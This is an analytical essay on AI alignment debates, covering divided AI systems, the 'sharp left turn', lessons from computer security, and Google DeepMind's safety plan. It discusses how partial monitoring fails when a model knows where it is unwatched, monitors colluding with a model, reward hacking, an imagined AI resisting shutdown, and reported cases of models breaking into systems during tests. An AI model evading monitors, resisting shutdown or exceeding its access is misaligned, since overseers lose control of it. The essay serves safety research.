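Soares is pessimistic because he thinks few people are working on the part of alignment that matters, not because he demands perfection or thinks the problem is extraordinarily hard. He is willing to call a system "safe" if it has less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he considers proofs of safety for general AI a silly aim. He expects alignment to be about as hard as mastering other scientific fields.

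### Does useful work need general capability?

Soares uses "useful" to mean useful enough to end the period in which any developer might build a catastrophic system. A tool that designs better batteries would be useful in the ordinary sense but would not help end that period.

Drexler answers that people confuse an ability with a creature that has it. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) attributes this confusion to biology, since every intelligence people knew until recently had evolved. An organisation can do things that none of its members could do alone, and he expects the same of AI services. According to *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, he thinks AI products will automate one task after another in AI development. The technology could then improve itself rapidly without any single agent improving itself, and people could use the resulting services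 to make agents safe.

The evidence since 2025 supports parts of both views. ARIA gave up on developing specialised AI because it expected general models to acquire most of the same abilities. This suggests Soares is right about the components, since the best component for a narrow job will often be a general model. But a general model can do a narrow job without anyone having to trust it. For example, nobody had to trust the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because a computer could check their proof.

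It is less clear that jobs like this add up to what Soares has in mind. Anthropic's AI agents reduced failures that researchers could measure, but models remain poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. A plan to make the world safe probably needs a lot of this judgement. People could supply it, as Drexler intends, but they may be too slow.

### Will goals carry over?

Soares cares most about the premise about goals. In a companion essay, he predicts that some developer will eventually produce an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, letting it master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects the AI to stop behaving well when it happens. The turn doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

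His main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but those apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. These drives spread their genes well enough at the time. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics, they invented contraception rather than beginning to eat and mate for the sake of their genes.

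Soares also gives a reason to expect something similar in AI. Clear thinking helps with almost every task, so many different kinds of training push a system towards the same good habits of thought. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers want, because a system can think clearly while pursuing almost any goal.

He imagines a team that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to follow objectives in plain English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Later the AI becomes capable enough to see that it will achieve little in the real world if someone switches it off. What it learned about thinking clearly still applies in the real world, but its habit of letting a character remove it from a game may not survive.

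Christiano mainly objected that this is too vague to check. ARC's researchers write down specific ways a system's abilities might extend beyond its training. The system might learn a model of cause and effect that holds everywhere, follow longer chains of valid deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after release. The researchers then ask whether a given safety method would extend along with those abilities. Christiano said this approach had turned up real problems, but none that looked fatal.

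Wentworth replied that stating the problem precisely may be the hardest part, and that people who work only on what they can already state may never manage to do so. He also thought that Christiano's method would overlook dangers nobody has thought of yet. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer to stop fixing a known weakness because the real problem is that security is hard, though he admitted this was not a fair summary of Wentworth's view. Wentworth could be right, but Christiano's method has the advantage that other people can find out where it goes wrong. Richard Ngo, the other researcher behind the imaginary dialogue, gave Soares's view a probability of around 20 per cent, which is high enough to need a plan.

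*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute from early 2025, agrees with critics that evolution is a poor model of AI training. It instead imagines a designer who gives the first humans an ability to learn and a set of drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, is satisfied, and leaves. When she comes back, they are exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to reduce the hunger she gave them. The drives still work, but humans have kept inventing options she never considered when she chose those drives. An AI that makes its own discoveries could surprise its developers in the same way.

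The review also presents the opposite case, that good goals generalize further than abilities do. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still oppose making one, and an AI that had learned this preference could apply it long after it knew more biology than anyone else. This argument assumes the disputed point, that the AI has learned the preference in a form that still applies after new discoveries.

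How much this matters depends partly on supervision. The designer was away for 100,000 years, while developers can check on an AI every few minutes and tell it what they think of each new option. The review is mostly pessimistic about whether people can keep up. But if supervision makes the difference, the second premise is true of capable systems only when people leave them alone, and a work-around could include a limit on how long they go unsupervised.

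Events have confirmed the half of Soares's prediction that concerns abilities. The review remarked that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, and AI abilities have extended a long way since then. The evidence for the half about goals is much weaker. In the cybersecurity tests that accidentally connected Claude models to the internet, the models' skill at breaking into systems carried over to real organisations, but their caution didn't. This matches the pattern Soares describes on a small scale, but the models were still trying to complete the task they had been set, and nothing in the incidents looks like a sudden change of goals. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their abilities were limited, so this premise may not have been properly tested yet.

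Soares said in 2022 that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify the levels in advance. He also said that his view has an "inconvenient property", since he expects little warning beyond the evidence people already have. He may still be right, but his objection is hard to test in advance, a weakness it shares with many of the plans he criticises.

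### Too weak, or the whole problem in one part?

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that a divided system must be useless or dangerous. That conclusion also requires that a misaligned mind in one part would make the whole system unsafe, and whether it would depends on what that part can affect.

If a hostile AI can only submit proofs to a sound checker, the whole alignment problem remains unsolved inside the AI, but people can still use its theorems. Soares's dilemma therefore fails as a general claim. Wentworth's complaint that alignment proposals play a shell game with the difficulty has the same limit, because it matters which part of a system the difficulty ends up in, and some parts are much easier to secure than others.

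A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay defended division on other grounds. If three people plotting something are forced to communicate only through a workplace chat program, their plot becomes much easier to follow, even though their minds are as hard to read as before. Similarly, once a system has separate modules, people can learn a lot by watching what passes between them. The participant claimed only that dividing a system lets designers work on the hard problems separately, not that it makes those problems disappear. The plotters could still use a code, and very capable AI systems might be good at inventing one.

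The dilemma is much stronger for parts whose work nobody can check, such as CaMeL's planner or an AI that decides which research to pursue. If such a part is misaligned, confining the other parts doesn't fix it. So far, experience with divided systems supports Soares's view for work that depends on judgement and Drexler's for work that people can check. Barriers also have to contain the part behind them, and OpenAI's isolated test environment failed to do this.

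### Will undivided systems arrive first?

A colleague asked Soares why he didn't count Drexler's work as an attempt to solve the central problem. Soares answered mainly that he expected undivided systems to become more capable rapidly and end the world before people with divided systems could save it.

Drexler thinks designers have practical reasons to prefer divided systems, such as more reliable answers, and that organisations are already moving in this direction as they adopt AI. But according to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he mostly doesn't explore when people might want agents anyway. Many people clearly do want them, since companies already sell general agents that browse the web and run commands. Protections such as CaMeL also make an agent less useful at some tasks. Soares was largely right on the narrow question of which kind of system comes first.

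His argument also requires the undivided systems to become catastrophic before anyone can respond. A participant in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a discussion prompted by a 2025 book that Soares co-wrote, doubts this. The participant expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI exceeds human experts but can't take over the world alone, and thinks the outcome depends on what people do, with help from other AI systems, while AI is in that range. AI now exceeds most experts at some kinds of mathematics and has not taken over, so some such range exists, though nobody knows how long AI will stay in it.

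Carlsmith describes the timing in terms of a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Better safety methods extend the range, good measurements of risk show where it ends, and restraint keeps the frontier from going past that point. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it with, and the patience to wait until the way is clear.

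Dividing a system extends the safety range, but it doesn't slow down developers who leave their systems undivided. Anyone who proposes a divided design to make the world safe, and not only to build a safer product, therefore also needs either a reason to expect other developers to hold back or defences that work if they don't.

### Why "maybe it is easy" is not a plan

Some people respond to Soares by saying that alignment might turn out to be easy. He agrees that it might, but points out that saying so "is not the same as solving the problem". Researchers would still need to know what to do if alignment turned out to be hard.

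Carlsmith's framework makes the point more exactly. He separates how hard the technical problem is, which nobody controls, from how well people would cope with each degree of difficulty, which they can improve. The overall chance of avoiding failure is

P(success) = Σ P(difficulty) × P(success given that difficulty)

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment is easy, a 40 per cent chance that it is moderately hard and a 20 per cent chance that it is very hard. Suppose careful training alone would succeed 95 per cent of the time in the easy case, 20 per cent in the moderate case and never in the very hard case. The overall chance of success is then 38 + 8 + 0 = 46 per cent. Most of this comes from the easy case, where a better plan could add at most 2 points. A work-around that raised the chance of success in the moderate case from 20 to 60 per cent would add 16.

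Carlsmith is disturbed that so many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". He also warns against planning only for the worst case. People who prepare mainly for a world where anyone could turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence may end up favouring very coercive forms of world government, and people who insist on provable safety may neglect ordinary measures that would help more.

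The suggestion that alignment may be easy is more useful with a reason. The argument that people's preferences extend further than their abilities is a reason to expect alignment to be easier than Soares thinks. Researchers can test this argument by training a model to hold a preference, giving it new knowledge and options, and checking whether the preference persists.

### Giving up too soon

People can also make the opposite mistake and work around a problem that they could have solved. Soares made this complaint about the whole field in 2022, saying it had "contingency plans with no work going into a Plan A". He thought at least nine of the approaches he reviewed either avoided the central difficulty or assumed it away, while about three of those his own institute supported attacked some part of it. He was glad that some people were looking for ways around the problem, but he did not want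 nearly everyone to do so.

Giving up on a solvable problem can mean losing a lot. Carlsmith cares most about what he calls transition benefits, the help that safe superintelligent AI could give with designing its successors, governing AI and making wise decisions. If people settle for costly non-failure, they go without much of this help and may find it harder to stay safe later. A work-around may also need constant upkeep. A pause lasts only as long as countries enforce it, and people who merely handle superintelligent agents have to keep up the restrictions.

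But a direct solution has conditions too, including enough time. Soares estimated that, at the previous decade's pace, the kind of research he favours would take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI. He hoped that early breakthroughs or many more researchers would shorten this. If they don't, a direct solution would need a very long pause or some other work-around to keep the world safe in the meantime.

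One researcher whose work Soares criticised gave another reason not to attack the central difficulty at once: he could not see the hard part clearly, and feared that work aimed directly at it would miss the point. He preferred to make progress on related questions and return to it from time to time. This is sensible for an individual, provided that he does return, but it would be a poor policy if everyone followed it.

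### Work-arounds that share an assumption

Work-arounds that rely on the same assumption all fail if it is false, however many there are. If ten independent plans each have a 20 per cent chance of working, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. If all ten instead rely on one assumption that has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and each works two times in three when it is true, each plan still has a 20 per cent chance of working. But the chance that at least one works is then only 30 per cent.

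An eleventh plan with the same assumption would add almost nothing to the total chance of success, but a plan with the same 20 per cent chance of working that was independent of the assumption would raise the total to 44 per cent.

Alignment plans do share assumptions. Dung and Mai found that six of the seven techniques they compared depend on training generalising well, which Soares doubts will happen. Divided agents, gatekeepers and guardrails also depend on the developers of the most powerful systems choosing to use them, which has little to do with how AI works. If developers don't, improving the designs won't help much. A government-enforced pause doesn't rely on developers' goodwill in this way, so adding it to the list of plans could help more than adding another good design, even if the pause seems less likely to succeed than any of the designs.

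## How far the comparison with computer security holds

Most of the ideas in the case for separating trusted from untrusted parts come from computer security, as does much of the evidence. In some tests, for example, hired attackers could not get out of one compartment of a drone's computer. Whether this evidence applies to AI depends on how closely a powerful AI model resembles an attacker, which researchers disagree about.

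### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input then has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being bad. A computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

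Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similar example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. The expert adds that the main problem is the search for unusual cases, not the attacker's hostility. An AI that searches many plans for the highest-scoring one may also find the rare case in which a safeguard fails, even if it means no harm.

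The main argument for borrowing from computer security is that it favours safeguards that hold however the untrusted part behaves, so nobody has to estimate how often that part will behave badly.

### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky divides the skill of building secure systems into two parts. The first, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The second, the deeper half of what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the "security mindset", is redesigning the system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions.

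Suppose a computer stores its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. They could then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys. But an attacker who can read two hidden keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will get the other five too.

Someone with a security mindset tries not to assume that the password file will stay secret. They store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares it with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file still doesn't have the passwords, though they may be able to guess weak ones. Hashing therefore largely removes the file system from the trusted base, the set of things that must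 work for the passwords to stay secret.

Yudkowsky also gives an AI example, in which he proposed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more. This would be safe however fast the system improved, provided the measurement worked.

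Extra layers of protection can do harm. According to the essay *AI safety mindset*, the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. This meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers. Yudkowsky does want backup defences, but behind one main defence that should work by itself. He also concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so the shortest list of assumptions isn't always the best.

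The distinction is easier to apply to finished designs than to new ones. The expert in the dialogue can't say how to learn the deeper skill. Her best suggestion, which she expects to fail, is to write down why you believe the system is safe and check whether you believe each factual assumption.

### Useful systems and secure systems

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Ben Pace applies this thinking to AI research. Engineers usually make a system useful by understanding it better, which also reduces unpleasant surprises. Pace argues that this isn't enough when something much more powerful than the designers is searching for flaws. Google's engineers, for example, first made web search useful, then spent years stopping people from manipulating the rankings.

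Pace compares an AI system to a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish bad work, so the block becomes more useful. But inmates who were planning to dig a tunnel there will dig it in block 18. In the same way, tools that reveal part of what a neural network is doing could improve its work without making it secure.

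Suppose a prison has twenty blocks and the guards watch nineteen. They would catch 95 per cent of tunnels dug in random places, but none if the inmates know which block is unwatched and dig there. If the guards secretly choose a new block to leave unwatched each night, they again catch about 95 per cent of tunnels that take one night to dig, and more of those that take longer. Partial transparency can therefore add security, but only if the model can't work out where it isn't being watched. This is harder to rely on with models that often suspect when they are being tested.

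Rohin Shah replied that security against a powerful adversary is so difficult that developers should aim never to create one. They would still need a very reliable way to detect an adversary as it began to form, but until then nothing would be working against the detector. Supporters of Yudkowsky's view answered that he has the same aim, but they disagree with Shah about how hard it is to achieve.

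### Optimisation without an adversary

In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant makes the separate claim that strong optimisation magnifies small errors even when nobody is hostile. A random number drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 only about 0.003 per cent of the time, but the highest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96 per cent of the time.

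A small error in the target can also reverse the result. Suppose you draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one you keep is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, the one you keep is almost certainly near 1 for the first target and near 0 for the second.

Animals exploit badly chosen targets too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing in rubbish. The dolphin hid rubbish in a corner and tore off small pieces, earning a fish for each.

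The mistake was in the reward, so a barrier between the dolphin and the handler would not have fixed it. Garrabrant's claim is a good reason to distrust average performance, but it only partly supports separation. Confining an AI limits the options it can search through, but if the trusted specification is slightly wrong, the AI can still find the remaining option that scores best under it.

### Pope's objection

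Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, argued in 2023 that intuitions from security mislead people about machine learning. He said that most fields aren't like security, and that machine learning produces results that surprise experts from every other field. He added that nobody recommends a security mindset for raising children, the closest experience people have to giving an intelligent mind good values.

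Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will study it. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time does not face this problem, since the training algorithm will not adapt to defeat it. Users do attack finished models, but Pope observed that ChatGPT was not trying to break its own rules. He also thought perfect resistance was too much to ask. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but good people try to avoid such situations, and a well-trained AI could do the same.

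One commenter replied that the training algorithm searches for a program that scores well, and that this program may be an adversary even though the algorithm isn't. Developers therefore need to think like security engineers when they choose the objective and the data. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that a security mindset would be appropriate once one existed. They still disagreed about how much of the range of possible objectives and data leads to a misaligned AI.

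Pope seems right about the training algorithm, but developers also select among its results. Suppose a method produces a good model half the time, an obviously bad one 49 per cent of the time, and a bad one that passes every test 1 per cent of the time. A company that retrains until a model passes will release a bad one about 2 per cent of the time. If the method produces good models only 1 per cent of the time, and bad ones that pass every test still 1 per cent of the time, the company will release a bad one half the time, though no one is plotting in either case. Pope's argument therefore works well if alignment is fairly easy, as he believes, and much less well if it is hard.

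*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* adds that security researchers give credit only for demonstrable failures, and that people worried about AI had demonstrated very few. That standard is good, but the complaint is out of date, because models have since broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These break-ins showed recklessness more than a hidden plan.

### Developers train the system they distrust

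An AI developer has more control over its model than a computer security team has over its attackers. The developer chooses the model's training data and rewards, and can copy the model or rerun it from the same point thousands of times. *AI safety mindset* concludes that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, which has no close equivalent in computer security. It proposes asking whether the AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its developers have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to hurt anyone now.

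This weakens the case for separation as the main defence, since better training might make the model trustworthy. But a model can learn something other than what its training data was chosen to teach, as happened with the agent that ignored the coin.

The same control also makes separation easier. A company can use its own model to attack the barriers meant to contain it. AI systems will probably do more specialised jobs than employees, so developers can give them narrower permissions, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

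### The model may not be an adversary

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm its developers didn't intend, from mistakes. For example, an AI running a power grid might mistakenly burn out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They argue that ordinary testing works well against mistakes because no adversary is looking for gaps in the tests.

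If models cause harm only by mistake, designing for the worst possible behaviour is often wasteful, and agents protected this way complete fewer tasks. People in computer security make the same complaint about one another. In *Mickens on Security*, Schneier quotes the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that your adversary is either Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) or not-Mossad, and that a good password and some care with emails will probably be enough against not-Mossad.

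Developers don't know whether their model is harmless. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being about as difficult as the Apollo programme. The possibility that a model is harmless therefore makes separation less valuable, but still useful. A barrier that would stop an enemy also stops a careless model, and proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

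At the other extreme, a model might be far cleverer than any human attacker. *AI safety mindset* describes security against a superintelligence as unobtainable, partly because the people who read its messages are a weak point. The closest thing to an exception is a machine that reports whether mathematical statements are provable and can send only 20 bits, at fixed times, which still allows about a million different messages. Separation therefore looks most valuable for models that could do serious harm but couldn't defeat every barrier people know how to build.

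### Values are harder to write down than a security policy

A computer security policy can be as simple as "nobody may read a file above their clearance." There is no comparable statement of human values, so AI developers measure something simpler as a substitute. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores because we care about education, or counting steps because we care about health. CSET notes that good substitutes become harder to find as tasks become more complex.

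This difference weakens the case for separation the most. A trusted component can enforce only a property that somebody has managed to specify or that a trustworthy judge can recognise.

Security policies are also less complete than they look. In an example from *AI safety mindset*, a builder puts a password-protected machine in a fortress and proves that its program replies only "Yep" or "Nope" and never acts without the password. But the program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right letter.

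An attacker can use this delay to find the letters one by one. If the password has 20 lower-case letters, that takes at most 520 different guesses instead of up to about 2 × 10²⁸. Each guess has to be repeated many times to average out other delays. The builder had specified what the program replies but not when. The standard remedy is to make every refusal take the same time. Engineers know this because they have learned from attacks what security policies tend to leave out, but nobody has a comparable list of what descriptions of human values tend to leave out.

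### A catastrophe may allow no repair

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible when a failure destroys nothing important. Much of computer security works this way, with companies repairing flaws after somebody finds them. Shah and colleagues call the equivalent for new technologies "observe and mitigate" and recommend it for many risks, but not for harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to show by calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Schneier, in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, writes that attack always develops faster than defence, and that our inability to act in advance becomes fatal once an attack could destroy the species.

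Designing a system so that it can be repaired doesn't fully solve this. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky describes the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers had designed to receive software updates on Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to help manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

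This strengthens the case for separation. A mechanism for correcting mistakes is part of the trusted base, and it should be small and protected from whatever it corrects. If the battery update had been unable to change the antenna software, the engineers could have sent another update.

The secure aircraft computers are limited evidence that separation will work the first time, because they became secure partly through friendly attackers reporting problems between rounds. Nobody can safely test an AI capable of killing everyone that way. Yudkowsky compares relying on experiments with weaker models to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

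Several critics accept that there will be a first attempt that has to succeed, but think developers can learn a lot from earlier experiments. How much they can learn probably depends on the safeguard. A sound proof checker's guarantee still holds when the prover improves, whereas a weak model's good behaviour is much poorer evidence about how a strong model will behave.

### What AI developers have borrowed

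Google DeepMind's 2025 plan uses several methods from security. Researchers start with threat models, which describe who or what might cause severe harm and what abilities that would require. They then test whether a model has those abilities. If it does, the company adds protections and asks a red team to try to break them.

Shah and colleagues give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections or a weakened version of them to attack, because a real attacker might try much harder than the team does. They also want the team separate from the people who built the protections, or from outside the company, so that both groups are less likely to overlook the same thing.

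The results go into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. This is close to the exercise that the expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggested. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- **Supervision:** people or monitors would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time.
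- **Incentives:** training gave the model the intended goal.
- **Understanding:** researchers have analysed the model well enough to know that its outputs are safe.

They say that the first argument may stop applying soon and that the last is still far off. The argument from incentives has to deal with goals that don't carry over to new situations, and the argument from supervision has to show that AI monitors wouldn't collude with the model.

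The plan treats a possibly misaligned model much like an untrusted insider, with limits on its access and records of what it does. These measures are a second line of defence behind training, which is the order *AI safety mindset* recommends. But Shah and colleagues concentrate on protections that developers can add to current methods, because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

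Yudkowsky would probably call much of this ordinary paranoia. In the second dialogue, his security expert insists that nobody can add security to a finished product, and estimates that a new kind of secure system takes at least 50 per cent or two years longer to build, whichever is less. She adds that OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does. To secure an existing helicopter, Boeing's engineers had to divide up its software and rewrite parts of it. AI developers can't yet divide a trained network that way, so they mostly build protections around it.

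By late 2026, some AI companies had adopted outside review. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested an Anthropic model before release, and METR has reviewed the company's written risk assessments. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly on the argument that the model was unable to cause serious harm. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable.
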